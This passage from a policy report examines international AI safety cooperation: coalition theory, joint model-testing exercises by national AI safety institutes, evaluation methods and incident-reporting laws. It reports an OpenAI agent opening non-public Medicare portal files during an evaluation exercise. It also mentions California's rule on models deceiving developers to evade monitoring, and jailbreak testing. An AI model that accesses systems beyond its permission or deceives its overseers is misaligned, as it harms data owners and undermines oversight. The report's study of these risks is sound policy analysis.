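The model also assumes that benefits rise steadily with total effort, but for some AI risks, one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the rest were. Other risks may have an unknown threshold. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a catastrophe. When they do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though the players understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.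 Mengesha expects something similar among AI developers and governments while they disagree about which risks are unacceptable.

Barrett's model also leaves out rivalry. Its states, like Underdal's, don't mind if others gain more than they do, whereas the American government treats AI as a race with China. A government that thinks this way may reject a deal that benefits it if China would gain more.

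A coalition can keep its unpublished test results and methods to its members, whereas clean air reaches everyone. Outsiders can't free ride on information they never receive, so coalitions at the first two levels of depth can probably grow well beyond three members. The ten-member Network mostly does work of this kind.

### Different obligations, help and penalties

The five negotiating states assumed that they all had to adopt the same rule. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) showed that the trade-off depends on this assumption. If each member can set its policy at a different level, admitting a reluctant state need not reduce what the others do. The five could commit to one, three, five, eight and ten weeks in a single agreement, for an average of 5.4 weeks instead of one.

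Governments already write treaties with different terms for different members. Each member of the World Trade Organization has its own schedule of tariffs, and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits.

For AI, Gilligan's solution suits contributions such as money, staff and test results better than it suits costly rules for developers. A government may promise ten weeks of testing only because foreign competitors face the same delay, and it won't keep that promise if a rival state has promised one week. When strict states' commitments depend on what others do, the trade-off between breadth and depth returns.

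In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and colleagues looked for the trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties. They coded several features of each treaty separately, rather than giving it one score for depth, and estimated how each feature related to the number of countries that joined. They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to discourage countries from joining. Specific obligations did go with lower participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offered members assistance had substantially more members, and those with provisions for settling disputes also tended to have more.

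This is encouraging, but negotiators may include strong monitoring only in treaties that countries already want to join, which would hide any deterrent effect. Inspecting a frontier developer would probably also meet more resistance than monitoring most kinds of pollution. The finding on assistance applies more easily to AI. Sierra Leone or Kenya has more reason to accept a testing obligation if the agreement also pays for people to run the tests.

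A coalition can also make it costly to stay out. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) modelled fifteen regions that could join a club with a common minimum carbon price and a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no coalition with substantial emission cuts was stable. Modest tariffs brought in most regions, although a higher carbon price required a higher tariff.

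The same idea works in the ten-state model. If each member imposes a penalty of *t* on every outsider, in the same units as the table, the largest stable coalition rises from three members to 3 + 2*t*. A penalty of 1 sustains five members, who capture about 28 percent of the possible gain even after subtracting what the outsiders lose. A penalty of 3.5 brings in all ten states, leaving no outsiders to penalize.

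A coalition could penalise a state that neglects AI safety by withholding test results, computing power or access to its markets; a tariff would be an odd penalty. Nordhaus assumed that penalised countries would not retaliate, which may be reasonable for Norway but not for the United States or China.

### Starting with like-minded states

The usual argument for starting small is that the first members decide what later ones have to accept. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can end up with deeper cooperation by starting with its most committed states and gradually admitting others than by including everybody from the start.

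Hovi and Sprinz explain that when a group decides by unanimity and a rule stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, the least enthusiastic member can block the rule's adoption, but the most enthusiastic member can block its repeal. In 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the economic sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were in place, no single member could have them lifted.

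For AI, this mechanism would protect a strict testing rule from a new government that dislikes it, but it would also protect an outdated test. The rule must also be binding, because a government can stop following a declaration. A small group that wants to fix the terms for later members therefore needs something firmer than the Paris text.

Like-minded states such as Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, which all signed in Paris, could probably agree on a common form for incident reports within months. They would have more trouble obtaining reports, because most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

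The five-state example shows how serious this objection can be. Suppose developers release twenty frontier models a year, and sixteen of them come from the state that accepts only one week of testing. If the agreement includes that state and requires one week per model, independent testers get twenty weeks of testing a year. If the other four states go ahead without it and require three weeks per model, total testing falls to twelve weeks, all on the four models built in those states.

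Smaller states have some leverage because they control things that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Governments can also attach conditions to models that foreign companies sell in their countries. A coalition can sometimes get promises directly from American developers, as in Paris, but these are harder to enforce than to get while the US government stays out.

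### A tiered network

Another way to combine breadth with depth is to give members different rights and duties. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three tiers of membership for the Network shortly before its first meeting.

- **Core members** would be countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote on decisions, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. In return, they would need strong cybersecurity and would contribute to running the Network.
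- **Associate members** would be countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage. They would join working groups and use some of the shared resources, but would not vote.
- **Observers** would include other countries, international organisations, universities and companies. They would contribute expertise to particular projects.

The proposal's tiers follow Gilligan's logic, since a country with two evaluators doesn't have to match the British institute and doesn't hold it back. The proposal also includes joint funding so that members with little money can take part. Given what Bernauer and colleagues found about assistance, this funding may increase participation more than the tiers do.

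However, the tiers mostly sort countries by capacity, while Underdal's law is about willingness. The United States would clearly qualify as a core member, and Adan and colleagues thought it and Britain would probably hold the permanent positions in a small secretariat. Yet the American government is now the Network's most outspoken opponent of common international rules, so the least enthusiastic member would have a full vote on every attempt to deepen cooperation.

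Working groups deal with this better. Adan and colleagues warned that a growing Network might "end up settling for the lowest common denominator", and suggested that subsets of members work on the topics they care about. A member that dislikes a project can stay out without blocking it. The whole Network would still have to agree before it adopted the result as common practice, but the members that did the work could use it at home.

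Tiers could also make room for China. The British government invited Chinese officials to some meetings at Bletchley Park and not to others, and associate membership would make that arrangement permanent. If that went too far, the Network could admit individual bodies as observers, such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which has built widely used tests. Adan and colleagues favoured projects with a fixed end date for this purpose, because one that went badly would end by itself. However, China already complains about exclusive clubs and might not accept a lower rank than Australia or Kenya. It may not find associate membership much more appealing than being left out.

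### A contrast in supply chains

The United States does join small coalitions when the subject suits it. On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Six are also in the Network.

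Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a handful of countries. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 26 members (24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan) after its June summit, where 35 economies signed a looser statement on the opportunities of AI. Only ten signed the more specific declaration. Participation was narrower where the commitment was deeper, but timing explains part of the difference. According to A News, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign the declaration a week later. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described the signatories as the United States and nine partners.

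Washington is enthusiastic about this coalition, while the EU is reluctant. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* reports that the Commission had earlier objected to vague definitions and to the term "superintelligence", and worried about the EU's freedom to regulate.

The ten governments promised little. Their declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out what they regard as sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They say that protecting these is essential and that cooperation in enforcing their own policies is important. They also "resolved to establish working groups" and proposed five, on subjects from AI adoption to supply chain security. The text is not legally binding and provides no money. Bureaucracy Times raised questions about how governments would finance and monitor a proposed $250 million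 fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

Security here means protection against theft, smuggling and hostile control. None of the ten members promised to test a model or report an incident, so the declaration involves very little cooperation on AI safety. It still helps show how to choose members. Supply chain cooperation mainly benefits those who take part, which reduces free riding, and leaving China out is almost the purpose, because the members want to depend on it less. Leaving a country out of a safety coalition, however, is a problem, because a dangerous Chinese or American model can harm the members whether or not the country that built it has signed anything.

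VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Pax Silica by repeating China's opposition to closed and exclusive groupings. Pax Silica members that want China in a safety coalition will have to persuade Beijing that the coalition is not an extension of Pax Silica.

### Including the United States and China

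The argument for including both countries is that the models are there. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who helped launch the Call for Control, thinks guardrails are in both countries' interest. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he would prefer a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection. Jonas Gahr Støre, his Norwegian partner in the initiative, would like the G7 and G20 to take it up because they are more focused. The choice between the two groups matters a good deal because China belongs to the G20 but not the G7.

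The case against including both the United States and China is that they would have to agree to everything, and each sees the other as the main problem. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes American accusations that China extracts capabilities from American models, and Chinese accusations that the United States wants a monopoly. Even people who call for cooperation add conditions that the other side resents. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in a September essay that slowing AI down worldwide would require working with China, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

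Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Progress since then has been slow even by that standard. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways to warn each other about safety problems and share testing methods. VOA reported that the emergency channel the two sides had discussed in September was still not working and that officials mostly contacted each other directly. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued on 19 November, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons but does not mention AI.

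A single agreement that includes both countries would therefore probably stay at level one or two for some time. It could still be worth having, because a working channel between Washington and Beijing needs only two members and may prevent a crisis that no agreement among Finland, Canada and France could. But making deeper work among other states wait for it would be a mistake, because that would give the two most reluctant parties a veto over projects that don't require their consent, such as common test methods and incident reports. A limit on training dangerous models would need their consent, since nearly all the developers it would have to restrain are in the two countries that have not signed.

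## Testing AI models together

Members of the Network have tested AI models together three times, publishing the results in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They wanted to learn how to test rather than to decide whether particular models were safe, so they mostly chose models that anyone can download. The exercises give negotiators useful evidence of what happens when several governments try to measure the same thing.

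| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from other members | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same nine |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for hacking |
| Languages | Fourteen, in one of three tests | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
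| Test material | Public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| Main result | 94.8 to 96.4 percent correct in mathematics, after debugging | 85.1 and 73.7 percent of answers acceptable, on average | 46 and 23 percent of fraud and leak tasks passed, on average |

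### From choosing a risk to publishing a score

States testing an AI model together must first agree on the question they want to answer, though not on why they are asking it or which risk worries them most. Whether a model knows how to break into a computer and whether it will refuse to do so, for example, need separate tests. In July 2025, states divided the work. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Britain led tests of how well agents could solve hacking puzzles.

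Next, the states choose a model and a set of test tasks. They need the same version of the model, preferably run by the same company, because some companies compress a model or limit how much text it can read. The choice of tasks matters even more. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the choice of benchmark, or standard set of tasks, affected success at hacking more than any setting they varied. Both models they tested did much worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, than on the 79 tasks of Intercode. States can still contribute their own material. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July exercise, and France ran the tests on an additional model.

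Translation can change what a task measures. After members had translated more than 6,000 prompts for the February exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that literal translation was not enough, because names, places and literary references also need adapting. In July the translators also had to handle computer code. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and this mistake would lower the agent's score.

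The third step is to agree on prompts, settings and graders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how three institutes gave one model the same reading test in 2024. The model lost points for leaving out part of the right answer and for adding anything wrong. It scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. All three scores are valid, but the British one shows roughly what the model does with basic instructions, while the American one is closer to what it can do. States have to decide in advance which of the two they want to measure.

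Some settings matter for one model and not for another. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At high temperatures, one of the two models in the hacking tests solved fewer tasks, but the other did about as well as at lower ones, probably because its other settings already limited randomness. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), led to almost no more successes. Negotiating every setting in a treaty would waste effort. States can agree to try a few values on a small sample first and then record the ones they use.

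Graders need to agree more closely on what counts as an acceptable answer. Because people are slow and expensive, evaluators often have a second AI model judge the answers. In the February exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. In one test, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised him to consult a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged a breach of privacy.

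Agents were harder to grade. In July one judge disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so these percentages do not show how far the scores moved. But the judges were usually too lenient, so a state that relied on them would probably rate a model as safer than it is. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders.

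The states also have to agree on what counts as passing. In July, an agent failed if it carried out any part of a harmful request, refused a harmless task, or couldn't work its tools. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended in such technical failures. An average pass rate of 46 percent therefore doesn't mean the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54 percent of cases.

In principle each country then runs the test, but Singapore ran the February tests in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other members for grading, while Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Members can use different software, as in 2024, when some tests ran on Singapore's Moonshot platform and others on Britain's Inspect. They should agree on how many times to repeat each task. On Intercode, one model solved 49 percent of the tasks on some attempts but not on others,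 and the other model did so with 57 percent, so the result of a single attempt at such a task is partly luck. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that ten attempts were more than this test needed.

The main benefit of a joint test is that the institutes can compare results. In the 2024 mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the United States'. The standard error was about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and cut off long reasoning at different points. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. If each institute had published its own score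 and kept its code private, outsiders would have seen two competent governments report different results for the same model and had no way to find out why.

Comparisons between languages are less clear. In February, scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English scores, and most of the differences came from what the models wrote, not from graders' subjectivity. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. But on privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In July, English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40 percent, but only one of the two models showed this pattern. With 156 tasks, a model's score in one language has a margin of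 error of about eight points either way, which is too wide for a reliable ranking.

Finally, the states publish their results. They can leave open whether to name the models, but should agree on the wording and caveats. The February report names two models without disclosing which one scored 85.1 percent, so it is useful to evaluators but of little use to a government choosing between the two. Summaries also need checking. If the full report is right, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names the wrong model as the one that was sensitive to temperature.

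### The missing Americans and the tests that followed

The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States. Two pages from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), list the same countries as the reports. The change of administration may explain the first absence, since the February results came out three weeks after President Trump took office, but the lists give no reason for either absence.

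The July exercise still used American code. Seah and colleagues ran a version of Cybench, with accompanying agents, that had been built by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called. CAISI publishes this code for anyone to use, so it didn't need to take part. It is still active in the Network, though. It hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and in 2026 its staff and those of Britain's institute wrote a joint paper on how to analyse the records of AI tests.

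There is no public sign of a fourth exercise by the whole Network. The closest successor involved only two members, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports their joint test of whether agents can do routine office and customer service work without leaking data. In some of the 12 tasks it describes, agents did the work correctly but still mishandled the data, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

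Some pairs of institutes have also cooperated more closely than the Network as a whole. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024 on close collaboration between their institutes. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France, and the United States began a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each was released. Sharing an unreleased model with two institutes is less risky for a developer than sharing it with ten, especially if the developer already works with both.

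### What the members could put in writing

After San Diego, the members published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI summarised in February 2026. Few evaluators would dispute any of them. The members agreed that evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report each evaluation separately with its uncertainties. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, match the test conditions to the test's purpose, consider different languages and cultures, and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists.

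More specific guidance followed in July 2026 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. Evaluators should always score every model's answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings used to produce those answers if the purpose is to find out the most each model can do. This distinction would have resolved the argument over the 2024 reading test. Evaluators should also check automated judges against human graders on a sample, keep full transcripts, and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

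According to the Network, one of the most common mistakes is to refine a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, which inflates the score. The document therefore suggests a first trial on two to five questions, then refining the prompt on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With a set as small as July's 156 tasks, this would leave about 40 for the score, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The members acknowledge that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

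The guidance covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and tests that need expert graders. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. It does not cover how to interpret results.

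These gaps could be a sign of disagreement. The members listed five open questions in February. By July, Singapore had written about how to test whole AI systems, Canada about what information to share, and France about priorities when money is short, but each published under its own name. The Network's announcement, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), mentions no paper on the other two questions. One of these was whether evaluations should use risk models, accounts of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, it is difficult to say what a score means, and members who agreed on one would be much closer to agreeing on how to respond to the score.

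The other reading is that members sensibly started with what they knew best. They expect new evaluators to begin with automated tests, and they plan to turn to agents next. Their exercises support this reading, because one grader disagreed with humans on a third of tasks, which makes it a poor basis for common guidance. Secrecy may explain the gap on testing safeguards. Members have some experience with such tests, since more than a third of the February prompts were jailbreaks, but detailed instructions would also help attackers.

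The second reading seems right for agents, uplift studies and most of the other exclusions, but it is less convincing for the interpretation of results. Interpreting results is also a hard scientific problem, but the members have not said they will take it up, and a shared text on it would come closest to prescribing what governments should do. If the guidance on agents is published without covering what should follow a bad result, the first reading will look stronger.

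The document's effect on members is modest. Its advice is for third-party evaluators, and no government promises in the document to follow it. Like the earlier list of consensus points, it draws on American work. The Network has reached level two on the scale of depth, with more evidence of joint work than of obligation.

### The same score and a different verdict

Suppose two states jointly test whether a model will help with cyberattacks. They send it 1,000 malicious requests and it complies with 20 of them, or 2 percent. Both states accept the prompts, the grading and the margin of error, which puts the true rate between about 1.3 and 3.1 percent. The first state allows a model onto its market only if the measured rate is below 1 percent, and the second sets its limit at 5 percent. The first state therefore blocks the model and the second permits it, even though they agree about the test.

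A common limit would not necessarily fix this. If both states adopted 2.5 percent, the first might still block the model because it wants to be confident that the true rate is below the limit, and the top of the range is 3.1 percent. The second might still permit it because the best estimate is 2 percent. They would also have to agree on whether the developer or the public bears the risk that comes with uncertainty.

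States can have good reasons for different limits. One may have hospitals that run on old software, while another may host the developer and stand to lose jobs and tax revenue from a delay. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, points out that the same output can be low risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

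One prompt in the February exercise was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, fifty years after Eliot's death. In Britain and the EU, copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. An answer that is harmless in Canada may therefore break the law in France. Graders of agents faced a similar question when an agent sent a patient's personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. Some would call this a leak and others ordinary medical care, and both could be right because privacy rules differ between countries.

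A shared testing method is useful even if each country reaches its own verdict. CSIS compares it to a measuring stick on which each country chooses its own mark, as countries do with safety in cars and aircraft. A developer could have its model tested once rather than ten times, even if ten countries then made different decisions. Governments could also see whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. The arrangement suits states that worry about sovereignty, because each still decides for itself what risks to accept. It doesn't settle whether their laws allow them to use a foreign test.

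Governments can agree on how to evaluate models without getting closer to strict rules. Ten governments could adopt the Network's guidance in full and still allow the same models to be released as they would have without it. To reach a shared verdict on a model, they would have to negotiate a limit, how to treat uncertainty, and what happens when a model exceeds the limit. So far the Network has not tried to agree on any of these.

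### Who can test the newest models

The United States has the best access to the most important models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These agreements cover testing before release, and the developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the current administration's priorities.

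Test results depend heavily on whether a model's safeguards have been removed. If a model with safeguards refuses to write an attack program, the refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. If one institute tests a version without safeguards and another tests the public version, they may report very different scores for what both consider the same model, even if they follow the same guidance.

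Britain has comparable arrangements with some developers, including Microsoft, whose *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its partnerships with both institutes. Other members are trying to catch up. In June 2026 Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). South Korea's institute agreed with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluating models and agents. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) describes Anthropic as the fourth global AI company to work with the Korean government, after Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An agreement to explore access or cooperate on evaluation is weaker than having an unreleased model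 to test. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models.

The institutes' funding is also uneven, although comparable figures are scarce and dated. But funding doesn't determine access to models. The American institute had only a fraction of the British institute's budget in 2024/25, yet developers have strong reasons to cooperate with their home government.

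The joint exercises give a better idea of what a small institute has to pay for. One round of the July hacking tests involved 1,190 attempts per model, each of which could use up to 2.5 million tokens. The round would have cost about $30,000 per model if every attempt had reached that limit, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. An institute could afford this occasionally, but the members ran many rounds with different settings. People are harder to find than computing power. The fraud and leak tests produced about 2,800 records of agents at work, and someone fluent in the right language had to read each one.

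Members divided the work. Only Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes the AI Office's role in the hacking tests. Australia drew on researchers from a university, a national research agency and private firms. Kenya's graders could assess answers in Kiswahili, which most of the better funded institutes could not have checked themselves.

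This works well for models that anyone can download. But even a skilled institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Without access, Kenya could rely only on what the US or UK chose to share, and their agreements with developers may not allow them to share much.

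## Reporting AI incidents across borders

A government that cannot test a model before release may not learn of its dangers until something goes wrong and somebody tells it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Prime Minister Albanese later told the public about the agent.

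Common incident reporting, the third level of depth, is meant to shorten such delays. Several jurisdictions already require some form of incident report, so a common scheme could build on existing rules. But each legislature wrote its rules to inform its own officials, and those officials have to share very little of what they learn with anyone abroad.

### Six choices in a reporting scheme

States that want a common scheme have to answer six questions.

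1. What counts as an incident, and do near misses count?
2. Who has to report: the developer, the company using the model, or the organisation that suffered the harm?
3. Which body receives the report?
4. How long does the reporter have, and from what moment?
5. What does the report have to contain?
6. What may the recipient do with it, and may it tell another government?

Most laws define an incident by the harm it caused. This definition is fairly easy to apply, because harms such as a death or a power station shutdown are easy to recognise. But it leaves out near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes harm. A scheme that includes them will collect many more reports, and an office with five analysts may overlook an important one.

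When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is, although negotiators focus mostly on length. A limit of 72 hours from the event is very strict. If the 72 hours start when the developer discovers the event, a developer that rarely checks its logs could report months after the event and still comply.

The honesty of incident reports depends partly on whether they can be used against the people who file them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator then generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reported within ten days. An AI developer that expects every report to lead to a lawsuit will probably report late and say little. But a similar scheme for AI would be harder to agree on across borders, because a government whose files a foreign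 developer's AI agent has opened may want the developer penalized.

### The rules in force or adopted

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
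| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its model | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Closely follows California's definition | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, counted from the developer's knowledge |
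| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Cyber incidents above a set severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | The operator of the affected network, to the authorities for its sector or province | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No list of reportable incidents | Developers of the largest models monitor incidents and submit the results of their safety measures to the science ministry | None for a single incident |
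| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | No duty to report; the government may study cases in which AI infringed people's rights | None |

The EU's duty has applied since August 2025. The Act sets no deadline in days, so developers look to the code, which is voluntary but gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that has signed the code sends a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

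California's threshold is much higher. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that one incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it covers a narrow kind of near miss. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

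China's deadlines are by far the shortest, at one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, two for central government bodies and four for most others. They are also the hardest to compare with the others, because they apply to the organisation that runs the damaged network. China's 2023 rules for generative AI do require providers to report illegal content or illegal use to the authorities when they find it, but the rules set no deadline and have little to do with agents breaking into computers.

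Korea and Japan rely less on reports of individual incidents. A Korean developer above the law's computing threshold must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and the ministry can tell from the developer's submission whether that system exists. The ministry will not necessarily learn of a particular incident while it is happening. The laws also cover different models, so they would apply to different companies even if they defined incidents identically.

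### The OECD's common form

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has tried to provide a shared definition of AI incidents and a shared format for reporting them. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Its list of harms resembles the EU's but is broader, because it omits the word "serious" and includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard", a term that covers near misses.

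The OECD published the form in February 2025, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It has 29 criteria, covering what happened and when, how severe the harm was and who suffered it, which system was involved, and the data and task behind the failure. Only some are mandatory. The OECD based the form partly on its own system for classifying AI and partly on existing collections, including an independent incident database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Each country can add its own questions or attach its own legal consequences.

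States have so far treated the framework as a reference. When the European Commission published draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems in September 2025, it said it wanted its approach to align with the OECD's work. None of the laws in the table adopts the 29 criteria as its reporting form. California asks only for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. The OECD runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, but it draws mainly on news reports, so undisclosed incidents will not appear there.

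A common reporting form is the easiest part of a deeper agreement. The signatories of the Paris Declaration only recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, but they could adopt the OECD's existing categories. AI incidents in different countries would then at least be comparable. However, nobody would be obliged to report incidents on the form, and China, Singapore and Kenya are not OECD members.

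### The Medicare portal under each law

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the case. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients.

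| Law | Did OpenAI have to report it? | When the clock started | Duty to tell Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Doubtful | August, when OpenAI learned that its model was involved | None |
| California | Probably not | August, if reportable at all | None |
| New York | No, because the law does not yet apply | – | None |
| China | No | – | None |
| South Korea | No duty for a single incident | – | None |
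| Japan | No duty | – | None |

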